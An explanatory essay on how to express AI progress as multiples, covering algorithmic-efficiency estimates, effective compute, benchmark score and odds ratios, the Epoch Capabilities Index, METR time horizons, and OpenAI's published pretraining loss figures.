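The usual estimate is that better training methods are worth about a threefold increase in compute each year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, mostly from Wikipedia and newspapers. Ho and colleagues modified the Chinchilla formula so that the value of a parameter or a token grows by a constant percentage each year, then looked for the growth rates that best explained the losses.

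"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" compares about 90 versions of a formula for predicting a model's loss. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pretraining.

The size of the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 depends heavily on which quantity is used. OpenAI announced the two models about 34 months apart. If its methods improved at the average rate, they became 19 times as efficient, so the 67-fold increase in training compute was a 1,300-fold increase in effective compute. The ends of the interval around that rate give increases of 360-fold and 7,500-fold. The 1,300-fold increase would cut the reducible loss to between a third and a quarter of its earlier value, depending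 on the Chinchilla fit used.

The average rate may also be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Whitfill suggesting that Ho and colleagues overestimated total progress by a factor of about ten, because models with better methods also tended to have more compute. Spread over a decade, that correction would lower the yearly rate only from about 2.7 to 2.2, but the error compounds in any long-run comparison.

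Test scores give a similar rate for more recent models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separated the effects of compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. Methods shared across the field raised them by about 0.69 between the first and last periods, so the same compute gave roughly double the odds, for instance a score of 57% instead of 40%.

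In the first period, getting that improvement from compute alone would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of the periods are just under 20 months apart, so this is a factor of about 3.5 per year. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard school competition problems, the factor was 11, or about 4.4 per year.

These are averages, and even after allowing for release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. Two models from the same company can therefore differ in efficiency by more than the field's progress over two years. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. Some of that advantage may come from compute that the study doesn't count, since Mertens and colleagues include the use of "teacher" models among a developer's methods.

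They also conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and they find that compute there grew nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. That factor looks much too large. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of six. Growth of nearly 5,000-fold would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but the estimate from its cluster was 2.7 × 10²⁶. One bad figure matters a lot when comparing two models, though it hardly affects an average over 809.

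### Catching up is faster than moving ahead

The rates are much higher if we count only the model that reached each score with the least compute. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed for a guessing-adjusted score of 15% on MMLU-Pro fell about 50-fold in roughly two years. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

One can also estimate the effect from the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, by fitting a line at each score level through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. For 2023 to 2025, the median estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 a year, while an average with subjective weights gives a factor close to 60. Estimates for individual score levels range from 2 to 30,000 a year, so both figures are very uncertain.

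Leaving out Grok-3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models that might inflate the result, only lowers the weighted average to 44 and leaves the median at 16. Many people think that xAI and Meta made up for weaker methods with huge amounts of compute when they trained these models, which makes almost any later model look efficient by comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached Grok-3's score level about a week later with roughly a fourteenth of the compute, and training methods certainly didn't improve fourteenfold in that week.

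Other biases are harder to remove. Later models are more likely to reason at length before they answer, which reduces training compute but uses more compute on every question. Their developers have also had more time to prepare them for the tests in the index. And a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one, so reaching a score takes less compute once another model has reached it. This doesn't help the developer of the largest model, which has no better model to learn from. A saving of 16 or 60 times a year is therefore a poor measure of how much better methods contribute to the next flagship model.

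Some of the agreement around threefold a year is also weaker than it looks, because the estimates measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three such estimates: the eight-month halving, a guess of "maybe ~4x/year" by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and a figure of 3 from the falling price of open models. The first is about pretraining, and the last is about the cost of using a model.

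"Methods" may be the wrong word, because much of the progress may come from better data. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares improvements in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo 2 with improvements in public training data over a similar period. GPT-2 was trained on about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, developers could use far larger collections, with classifiers to select the most useful text. A naive reading of the comparison, which Patel and Han warn against, is that better data accounts for most of the progress. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI says data quality may account for most of it, and adds that relaxing the usual assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

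### Two claims about particular models

The rates above are averages over many models, but a question about a new chatbot concerns just one. The best-documented case is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI estimated how much pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match it. As in its estimates for closed models, Epoch AI used a curve relating test scores to compute, this time fitted to OpenAI's own models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about 9 times GPT-4o's actual pretraining compute.

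The same method gave multiples between 1 and 100 across other tests and pairs of models, with a central estimate around 10. On about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts. OpenAI reported hardly any improvement in personal writing. So "nine times GPT-4o" fairly describes o1's performance on hard science questions, but not its usefulness as a writing assistant.

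The factor of 9 also includes the effect of longer thinking when the model is used. Epoch AI could separate this from the effect of training only for Claude, by assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. On that assumption, training and longer thinking each contributed roughly a factor of three. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens. A compute-equivalent gain counts the training compute that the developer saved but not this extra cost to the user.

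In September 2026, Magic, a company that wants to build AI coding agents, made a much larger claim. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) says that Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute, for around $500,000. Magic trained a series of models, using about ten times more compute at each step, and measured their losses on text kept out of training. It then read off the compute at which the resulting curve reached each competing model's loss.

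The losses are in bits per byte, which measures error per unit of raw text, so they don't depend on how each developer splits text into tokens. The table gives Magic's multiples for some of its tests.

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 29 | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers | 24 | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Step-by-step maths solutions | 72 | 127 | 58 | 15 |
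| Maths papers | 12 | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Computer science papers | 62 | 120 | 108 | 69 |

"About 50 times" is a fair middle value for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the multiple ranges from 21 to 127 depending on the text. The ranking of competitors also changes with the text. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra comes closest to Magic on maths solutions but is among the furthest behind on private code. Magic says it gives less priority to subjects such as local news and sport, so its advantage would probably be smaller for a general chatbot.

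Magic didn't have to extrapolate its curve far, because the competing models' losses mostly fall within the range of its own runs. Another company, Fireworks, checked the competitors' scores, but nobody outside Magic appears to have checked Magic's compute or losses.

Magic also claims, with less support, that matching its largest model with DeepSeek's methods would cost over $100 million, compared with the $4 million Magic spent. This estimate depends on how DeepSeek's loss would fall with more compute, and Magic had only DeepSeek's finished models from which to infer that. The multiples for V4 Flash and V4 Pro differ by nearly a factor of two in every row of the table, so the multiple may not stay the same for a still better model.

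For comparison, Magic cites gains of 2.5 times for Kimi K3 and 3.3 times for Meta's Muse Spark, both over Kimi K3's predecessor, Kimi K2. Dividing Magic's first three multiples over Kimi K2 by 2.5 would put Magic 12 to 23 times ahead of Kimi K3. But the division is valid only if Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, measured its gain on similar text and at a similar scale.

### The saving depends on the scale

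Multiplying and dividing gains like this is risky even when the tests match. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each change saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the savings gave a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the kind of network that language models commonly used before the transformer, but comparing the complete modern model with the LSTM directly showed only a 7.9-fold gain.

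A Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the parts around it don't fit it. Similarly, testing training methods one at a time exaggerates how much each of them contributed.

A larger problem is that, in the same experiments, the gain from replacing an LSTM with a transformer grew with compute. At a reducible loss of 3.4 the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, and at 2.5 it was 29 times as efficient. Extrapolating the trend to the compute that notable models used in 2017 gives a factor of 77. The same invention can therefore accurately be called an eightfold or a 77-fold improvement, depending on the amount of compute.

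A change in how developers divide a budget behaves in the same way. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended much larger models and less text than Hoffmann and colleagues later did. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, switching to the newer advice saves a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 11 at GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³. (The saving for the real GPT-3 was only about 3 under the same constants, because OpenAI had used a smaller model and more text than Kaplan's formula recommends.)

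Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts many past improvements as scale-dependent, and treats this as weak evidence against projecting past rates of progress into the future. If compute stopped growing, a good part of the yearly improvement attributed to better methods would stop too, because some of it came from using the same methods at a larger scale, where they help more.

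Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this explains most of the progress up to 2023. At the compute typical of that year, they put the total gain since the LSTM at 3,360-fold. That is roughly the product of a 352-fold gain from the transformer, a 3.7-fold gain from dividing compute budgets better and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else they count. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be as low as 20-fold.

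The figure of 3,360 is a long extrapolation, because the largest models tested had about 29 million parameters and the compute level for 2023 is tens of thousands of times what was used to train them. Raising or lowering the difference between the two scaling exponents by up to a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The finding that the gain grows with scale is much more certain than the size of the gain at the frontier.

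Because the gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of improvement also depends on which older method is used as the reference. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year and never changes the method. Its methods appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. The improvement is zero when the reference is an ordinary transformer, over which Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold advantage. A claim that a new model has "ten times the effective compute" of its predecessor therefore needs to name the reference method, even when everyone agrees on the FLOP count.

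### When the old method can never catch up

Sometimes no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one. The multiple is then infinite, or more properly undefined.

Under the Chinchilla formula, if the old method were limited to GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, a larger model would reduce the size error but not the text error. Its loss could never fall below about 1.94 under the published fit, or 1.95 under the refit. No amount of compute would let it match a new model with a loss of 1.9, so the compute multiple would be infinite. With unlimited text, the old method could reach the same loss, and the multiple would be finite.

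Whether the multiple is infinite can depend on the fit. Under the published constants, reaching a loss of 1.75 takes about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The irreducible loss, E, is 1.82 in the refit, so no amount of compute would be enough. Nobody knows the true value of E well enough to say which is right, and the uncertainty matters most for the best models, whose losses are closest to E.

The limit is often more obvious with abilities. A model that takes only text can't describe a photograph, however much text its developer trains it on. The gain from adding images is therefore infinite if the comparison includes that ability, but may be close to 1 if it doesn't.

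Large finite multiples can be almost as hypothetical as infinite ones. Epoch AI points out that there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's. A developer could generate more text with other models, but that would probably change the scaling law too. A 10,000-fold compute gain over a model like Grok 4 would therefore refer to a training run that nobody could carry out with the old method.

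## Can test scores be turned into a multiple?

GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's strongest model at hacking tasks until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to a launch report carried by Formosa Deportiva, Astra scored 100% on one hacking test and Sol scored 5.5%, while on another Astra scored 42% and Sol 30%. Dividing the scores makes Astra 18 times as good as Sol on the first test and 1.4 times as good on the second.

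The 18 is a mistake. The launch report compared Astra's score on an older test with Sol's score on a newer version. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives both models' scores on each. On the older test, ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%, a multiple of 1.3. On the newer version, which uses only flaws from June to August 2026, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, a multiple of 7.1.

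Even the 7.1 is unreliable. The newer test has only 20 flaws, all in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In a footnote, OpenAI calls Sol's 5.5% an artefact of the test's 300-turn limit and reports that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Using 11.5% lowers the multiple from 7.1 to 3.4, although Sol's two scores differ by only about one flaw in 20. OpenAI gives no second score for Astra, so it isn't clear how much a looser limit would have helped it.

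### Scores, errors and odds

One can also divide the older model's failure rate by the newer one's, or compare the models' odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure. The table shows all three comparisons for OpenAI's figures. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code.

| Test | Sol | Astra | Ratio of scores | Ratio of errors | Ratio of odds |
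|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 1.3 | Infinite | Infinite |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 39.0% | 7.1 | 1.5 | 11 |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| SRE-Bench, up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% | 1.4 | 39 | 56 |

The ratio of scores can't get large once the older model does well. Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, so no successor can score more than 1.27 times as high. The ratio of errors stays close to 1 when both models fail most of the time, and grows without limit as the newer model approaches a perfect score. The ratio of odds is the product of these two ratios, so it can become huge when the older model scores near zero or the newer one scores near 100%.

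A company can use the ratio of scores to estimate how many more jobs the new model will finish. If it pays someone to clean up after every failure, the ratio of errors matters more. On SRE-Bench with four attempts, failures fell from about 31 in 100 to fewer than 1. But either ratio applies only to jobs with the same mix of difficulty as the test, and the test's designers chose that mix.

Tests on which almost everyone does well are called saturated, and they can hide large differences. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, Astra scored 98.5% and Sol 97.5%. On the much harder ARC-AGI-3 the scores were 99.9% and 7.8%, a ratio of 13. (OpenAI ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with its own test software, which changes two settings, so the model may not deserve credit for the whole difference.)

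Guessing also complicates ratios between low scores. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25% on average. A model that improves from 30% to 40% has 1.33 times the score, but its margin over guessing has tripled, from 5 points to 15.

Even a better ratio would vary from skill to skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the same two models, found average success rates of 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol on long hacking scenarios, a ratio of 2.2. The models scored 100% and 85% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in shorter tasks, and 52% and 51% at evading detection.

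### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get around saturation by combining many tests into one scale. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that three numbers determine a model's score on a benchmark:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a slope and a difficulty. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope describes how quickly scores rise around that point. It is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, and shallow when they range from easy to very hard.

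On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, models with capabilities of 2, 3 and 4 would score 50%, 88% and 98%. The formula accounts for saturation, so the first step in capability adds 38 percentage points, while the second, which is the same size, adds only 10.

The formula also explains why odds ratios differ so much between tests. Rearranged, it gives the natural logarithm of the odds as slope × (capability − difficulty). When one compares two models on the same benchmark, the difficulty cancels out and the slope remains:

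ratio of odds = exp(slope × difference in capability)

Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, a difference of 1.05. GPT-5's odds of answering correctly would be 2.9 times GPT-4's on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and 67 times on one with a slope of 4. So even if capability were a single quantity that every test measured perfectly, tests with different slopes would give different multiples.

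The method estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, since none of them is known in advance. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to fit the predicted scores as closely as possible to the real ones. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. For example, an old model might have scores only on easy benchmarks and a new one only on hard benchmarks, but models from the years between have scores on some of each.

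The scale's zero is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, and so all the predicted scores too. The size of a unit is also arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

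### What can be done with index points

The ratio between two ECI scores depends on where the scale puts zero, so it doesn't show how many times better one model is than another. GPT-4 has 125.8 points on the ECI, GPT-5 has 150.0 and GPT-6 Astra has 167, which makes Astra's score 1.11 times GPT-5's. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the index would fit the benchmark results exactly as well, but the ratio would be 67/50, or 1.34. Subtracting 140 would make it 2.7. Existing scales also give different ratios, with GPT-5's score 1.19 times GPT-4's on the ECI and 1.66 times GPT-4's on the scale in the original paper.

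Differences between scores are more useful. GPT-5 is 24.2 points above GPT-4, and Astra is 17 points above GPT-5. The second gap is 0.7 times the first, regardless of where the scale's zero is or how large its unit is. For this reason, Ho and colleagues suggest using the familiar gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as a unit. They describe o1-mini, a small reasoning model, as half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. In the same unit, Astra is 0.7 jumps better than GPT-5.

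Dividing one rate of progress by another also gives a multiple. OpenAI's flagship models gained roughly 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which were released about 29 months apart, and roughly 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra, which were released about 13 months apart. Progress was therefore about 1.6 times as fast in the second period.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has used this kind of multiple for Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure compares rates of improvement, so it doesn't mean that any Anthropic model is 1.9 times as good as another. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning around it. According to METR's *Independent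 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions.

It is easy to see a change of pace that isn't there. Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration in the historical data, with capabilities growing 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. But when they ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average.

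Even the differences between scores depend on the assumptions behind the scale. Epoch AI writes that a gain of 10 points should "in theory" be equally impressive at 100 and at 140. This is because the method uses the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale more than others. The scale is least certain at the top. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

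A bigger assumption is that one number can describe a model. In the same paper, Claude models did better than their overall capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. The index is therefore a poor guide to the gap between a Claude and a Gemini model for someone who only writes code. It also leaves out speed and price, which affect how much better a chatbot seems to its users.

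### From index points to compute

Although the index has no natural unit of its own, one can convert a difference on it into a multiple of compute. Ho and colleagues assume that within a family of models trained by the same recipe, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from each e-fold (2.7-fold) increase in compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods. If better methods raise b by Δb, the compute needed to reach the old capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). For Meta's first LLaMA models, k was 0.18. Among leading models, b rose by 0.30 a year, so a year of better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of exp(0.30/0.18), or about 5, with a 95% interval of 2 to 10. This factor, estimated here from test scores, is the yearly saving used to calculate effective compute.

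The same formula can convert the whole gap between two models into a multiple of training compute. For the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the multiple is how many times more compute a developer with a fixed recipe would need to gain that much capability. The last column of the table gives this multiple for the value of k from each of the three families in the paper.

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Worth per year, as compute | Gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as compute |
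|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2–10) | 340 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1–10) | 190 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7–50) | 6,300 times |

So GPT-5 was worth between 190 and 6,300 times GPT-4's compute, depending on which of Meta's model families is used to estimate k. The range is so wide because k is in the exponent and each k comes from only four models. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, but they had no strong reason to exclude it. They also fitted one line through every model with a compute estimate, which gave a k of 0.22 and would lower the multiple to about 120. That line is probably too steep, since models with more compute also tend to be built with better methods.

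There is good evidence for the straight line, at least within a model family. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected benchmark results for 77 base models from 21 families and looked for a few underlying scores that could reproduce the whole table. One score, a kind of weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the first score rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit).

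But every family had its own line. The model that Ruan and colleagues propose lets both the starting level and the gain from extra compute differ between families, because developers use different data and methods. The StarCoder family, for example, is trained mainly on code. The lines are still useful for forecasting, since one can predict performance on harder benchmarks from performance on simple ones, without using compute at all. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a series of actions.

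Reasoning models fit the formula badly. The main analysis by Ruan and colleagues covers only base models. A reasoning model's score depends partly on how long it runs before answering, so the same trained model can have several capability scores for one amount of training compute. The Rosetta Stone paper puts GPT-4.5's capability at 2.09 and GPT-5's at 2.65, and with the first LLaMA family's k that gap converts to about 22 times the compute. Yet GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The 22 may be a reasonable guess at the increase in effective compute, but not at the ratio of training operations.

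### Was GPT-5 as big a step as GPT-4?

When GPT-5 came out, many people wanted to know whether it improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Epoch AI tried to answer this by comparing percentage-point gains on benchmarks, and found large improvements in both steps.

Epoch AI had to measure the two steps on different tests because most benchmarks on which GPT-3 got a meaningful score were nearly saturated by the time of GPT-5. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 93% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. For each step, Epoch AI picked benchmarks that people in the field often cited at the time, especially ones on which the older model struggled.

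This captures what people noticed at each release, but it makes a large gain likely in both cases. A benchmark becomes popular partly because current models do badly on it and researchers expect the next ones to do better. Epoch AI itself calls the approach naive and the selection subjective. It also notes that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%, though both count as 5 points.

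On three of the benchmarks, Epoch AI had no results for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, so it used later versions, including one from April 2024 that was substantially better. The gains on those tests are therefore lower bounds. The comparison is decent evidence that GPT-5 was not a minor update, but it can't show which step was larger.

Epoch AI compared GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 using METR's time horizons, a measure that covers all three. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's.

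### Time horizons have a unit and a zero

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then has the model attempt the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, showing the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It describes task difficulty in human time, and the model itself may finish the tasks much faster or slower.

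In METR's table of January 2026, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes, about 61 times as long. Epoch AI had earlier reported a factor of 25 for the same two models. The multiple more than doubled without any change to the models because METR had revised its test. According to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, METR added tasks that take people longer and removed some flawed ones.

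The index gives a third answer. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² of 0.85). A fixed difference in capability therefore corresponds to a fixed multiple in task length:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

This gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of 48. Epoch AI's rougher rule is that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon when the ECI launched. By that rule, the 24.2 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 correspond to a factor of 29, and the 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra correspond to a factor of about 11.

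That last figure is the closest test scores come to a multiple like "Astra is ten times GPT-5". It is valid only if a rule fitted to earlier models still holds for much longer tasks, and there are reasons to doubt that.

### Is ten times longer ten times harder?

Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a tenfold increase, and so is raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the first is much easier. He reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, though METR's assumption works fairly well outside that range.

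The 61-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 combines a factor of 8.6, from 3.5 to 30 minutes, with a factor of 7.1, from 30 to 214 minutes. Counted in doublings, more than half of the increase was below 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for a model. GPT-5's successors start above that range, so a further 61-fold increase would presumably take considerably more improvement.

Measurement also gets worse as horizons grow. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks on which the model often fails, and by 2026 the best models were running out of them. In May, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol it published three values the following month, and cautioned that they were not robust. Here is what each implies when divided by GPT-5's 214 minutes:

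| METR's value for GPT-5.6 Sol | Multiple of GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 3 |
| 71 hours | 20 |
| Over 270 hours | Over 75 |

The multiples in the table mix two versions of METR's method. In March 2026 METR corrected the method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but the 214 minutes for GPT-5 predates the correction. If GPT-5's value fell by the full 20%, every multiple in the table would be a quarter higher. That change is small compared with the range for a single model, which is more than twentyfold.

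Using a different collection of tasks doesn't necessarily help. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which Astra had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Its estimate of the 50% horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra came close to saturating that collection as well. A horizon measured this way also can't be divided by one from METR's main table, where models may reason at length.

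### Half the time, or four times out of five

METR also reports 80% horizons, because few people would rely on a model that fails half the time. These are shorter than the 50% horizons and can give a different multiple for the same pair of models.

Suppose an old model has a 50% horizon of 1 hour, so its odds of success on a 1-hour task are 1 to 1, and those odds halve every time the task gets twice as long. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the task has to be a quarter as long, and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. A new model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, but its odds halve only when the task gets four times as long. To reach odds of 4 to 1, the task has to be a sixteenth as long, which is 37.5 minutes. The new model's horizon is 10 times the old one's at 50% but only 2.5 times at 80%.

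The multiples at 50% and 80% success agree only if both models' success rates fall equally fast as tasks get longer. If the new model can sometimes finish very long tasks but still makes careless mistakes on short ones, its multiple will be much larger at 50% than at 80%.

The gap between tests and work may be wider still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at OpenAI's data on the tasks its staff gave to its models. The length of task the models could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam also criticises extrapolating horizons from ECI scores, the method that produced the factor of 11 for Astra. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because software has to be able to mark each attempt as a success or a failure, while real work is messier. His data come mostly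 from OpenAI, with some from Google. People may also give harder tasks to better models, which would make progress look slower than it was.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports on METR's latest evaluations and concludes that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. One task asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Scored by the number of useful designs, every model would get zero, so one model's result couldn't be stated as a multiple of another's.

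## What did OpenAI's own loss figures show?

OpenAI's base models hardly got better at predicting text between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, then improved quickly in 2026. Outsiders learned this on 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured every model on the same snapshot of company code, which it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

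The figures are the best public evidence about OpenAI's pretraining. But they don't give a multiple, and for the years before 2026 they are a poor guide to how much the chatbots improved.

### The published numbers

OpenAI gave a few values in the text of its post and the rest as points on a chart. The table collects the values that someone has stated as numbers. The first two come from OpenAI's post and the last two from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The others appear in a reply from Anthropic, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper, listed the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

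| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | – |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| Model that began solving open maths problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | – |
| Range where Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | – |

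The perplexity column assumes that OpenAI used natural logarithms, which is how *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the chart. Mowshowitz also reads the chart as placing GPT-5.2 close to GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 close to GPT-4.5.

It isn't certain which model had the loss of 0.76. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw guesses from the chart's labels that the model behind OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining.

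### How an 8% change can matter

Perplexity fell from 2.69 for GPT-3.5 to 2.48 for GPT-4, or about 8%. Even from GPT-3.5 to the maths model, it fell by only a fifth. Yet Pachocki associates these small changes with large differences in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models.

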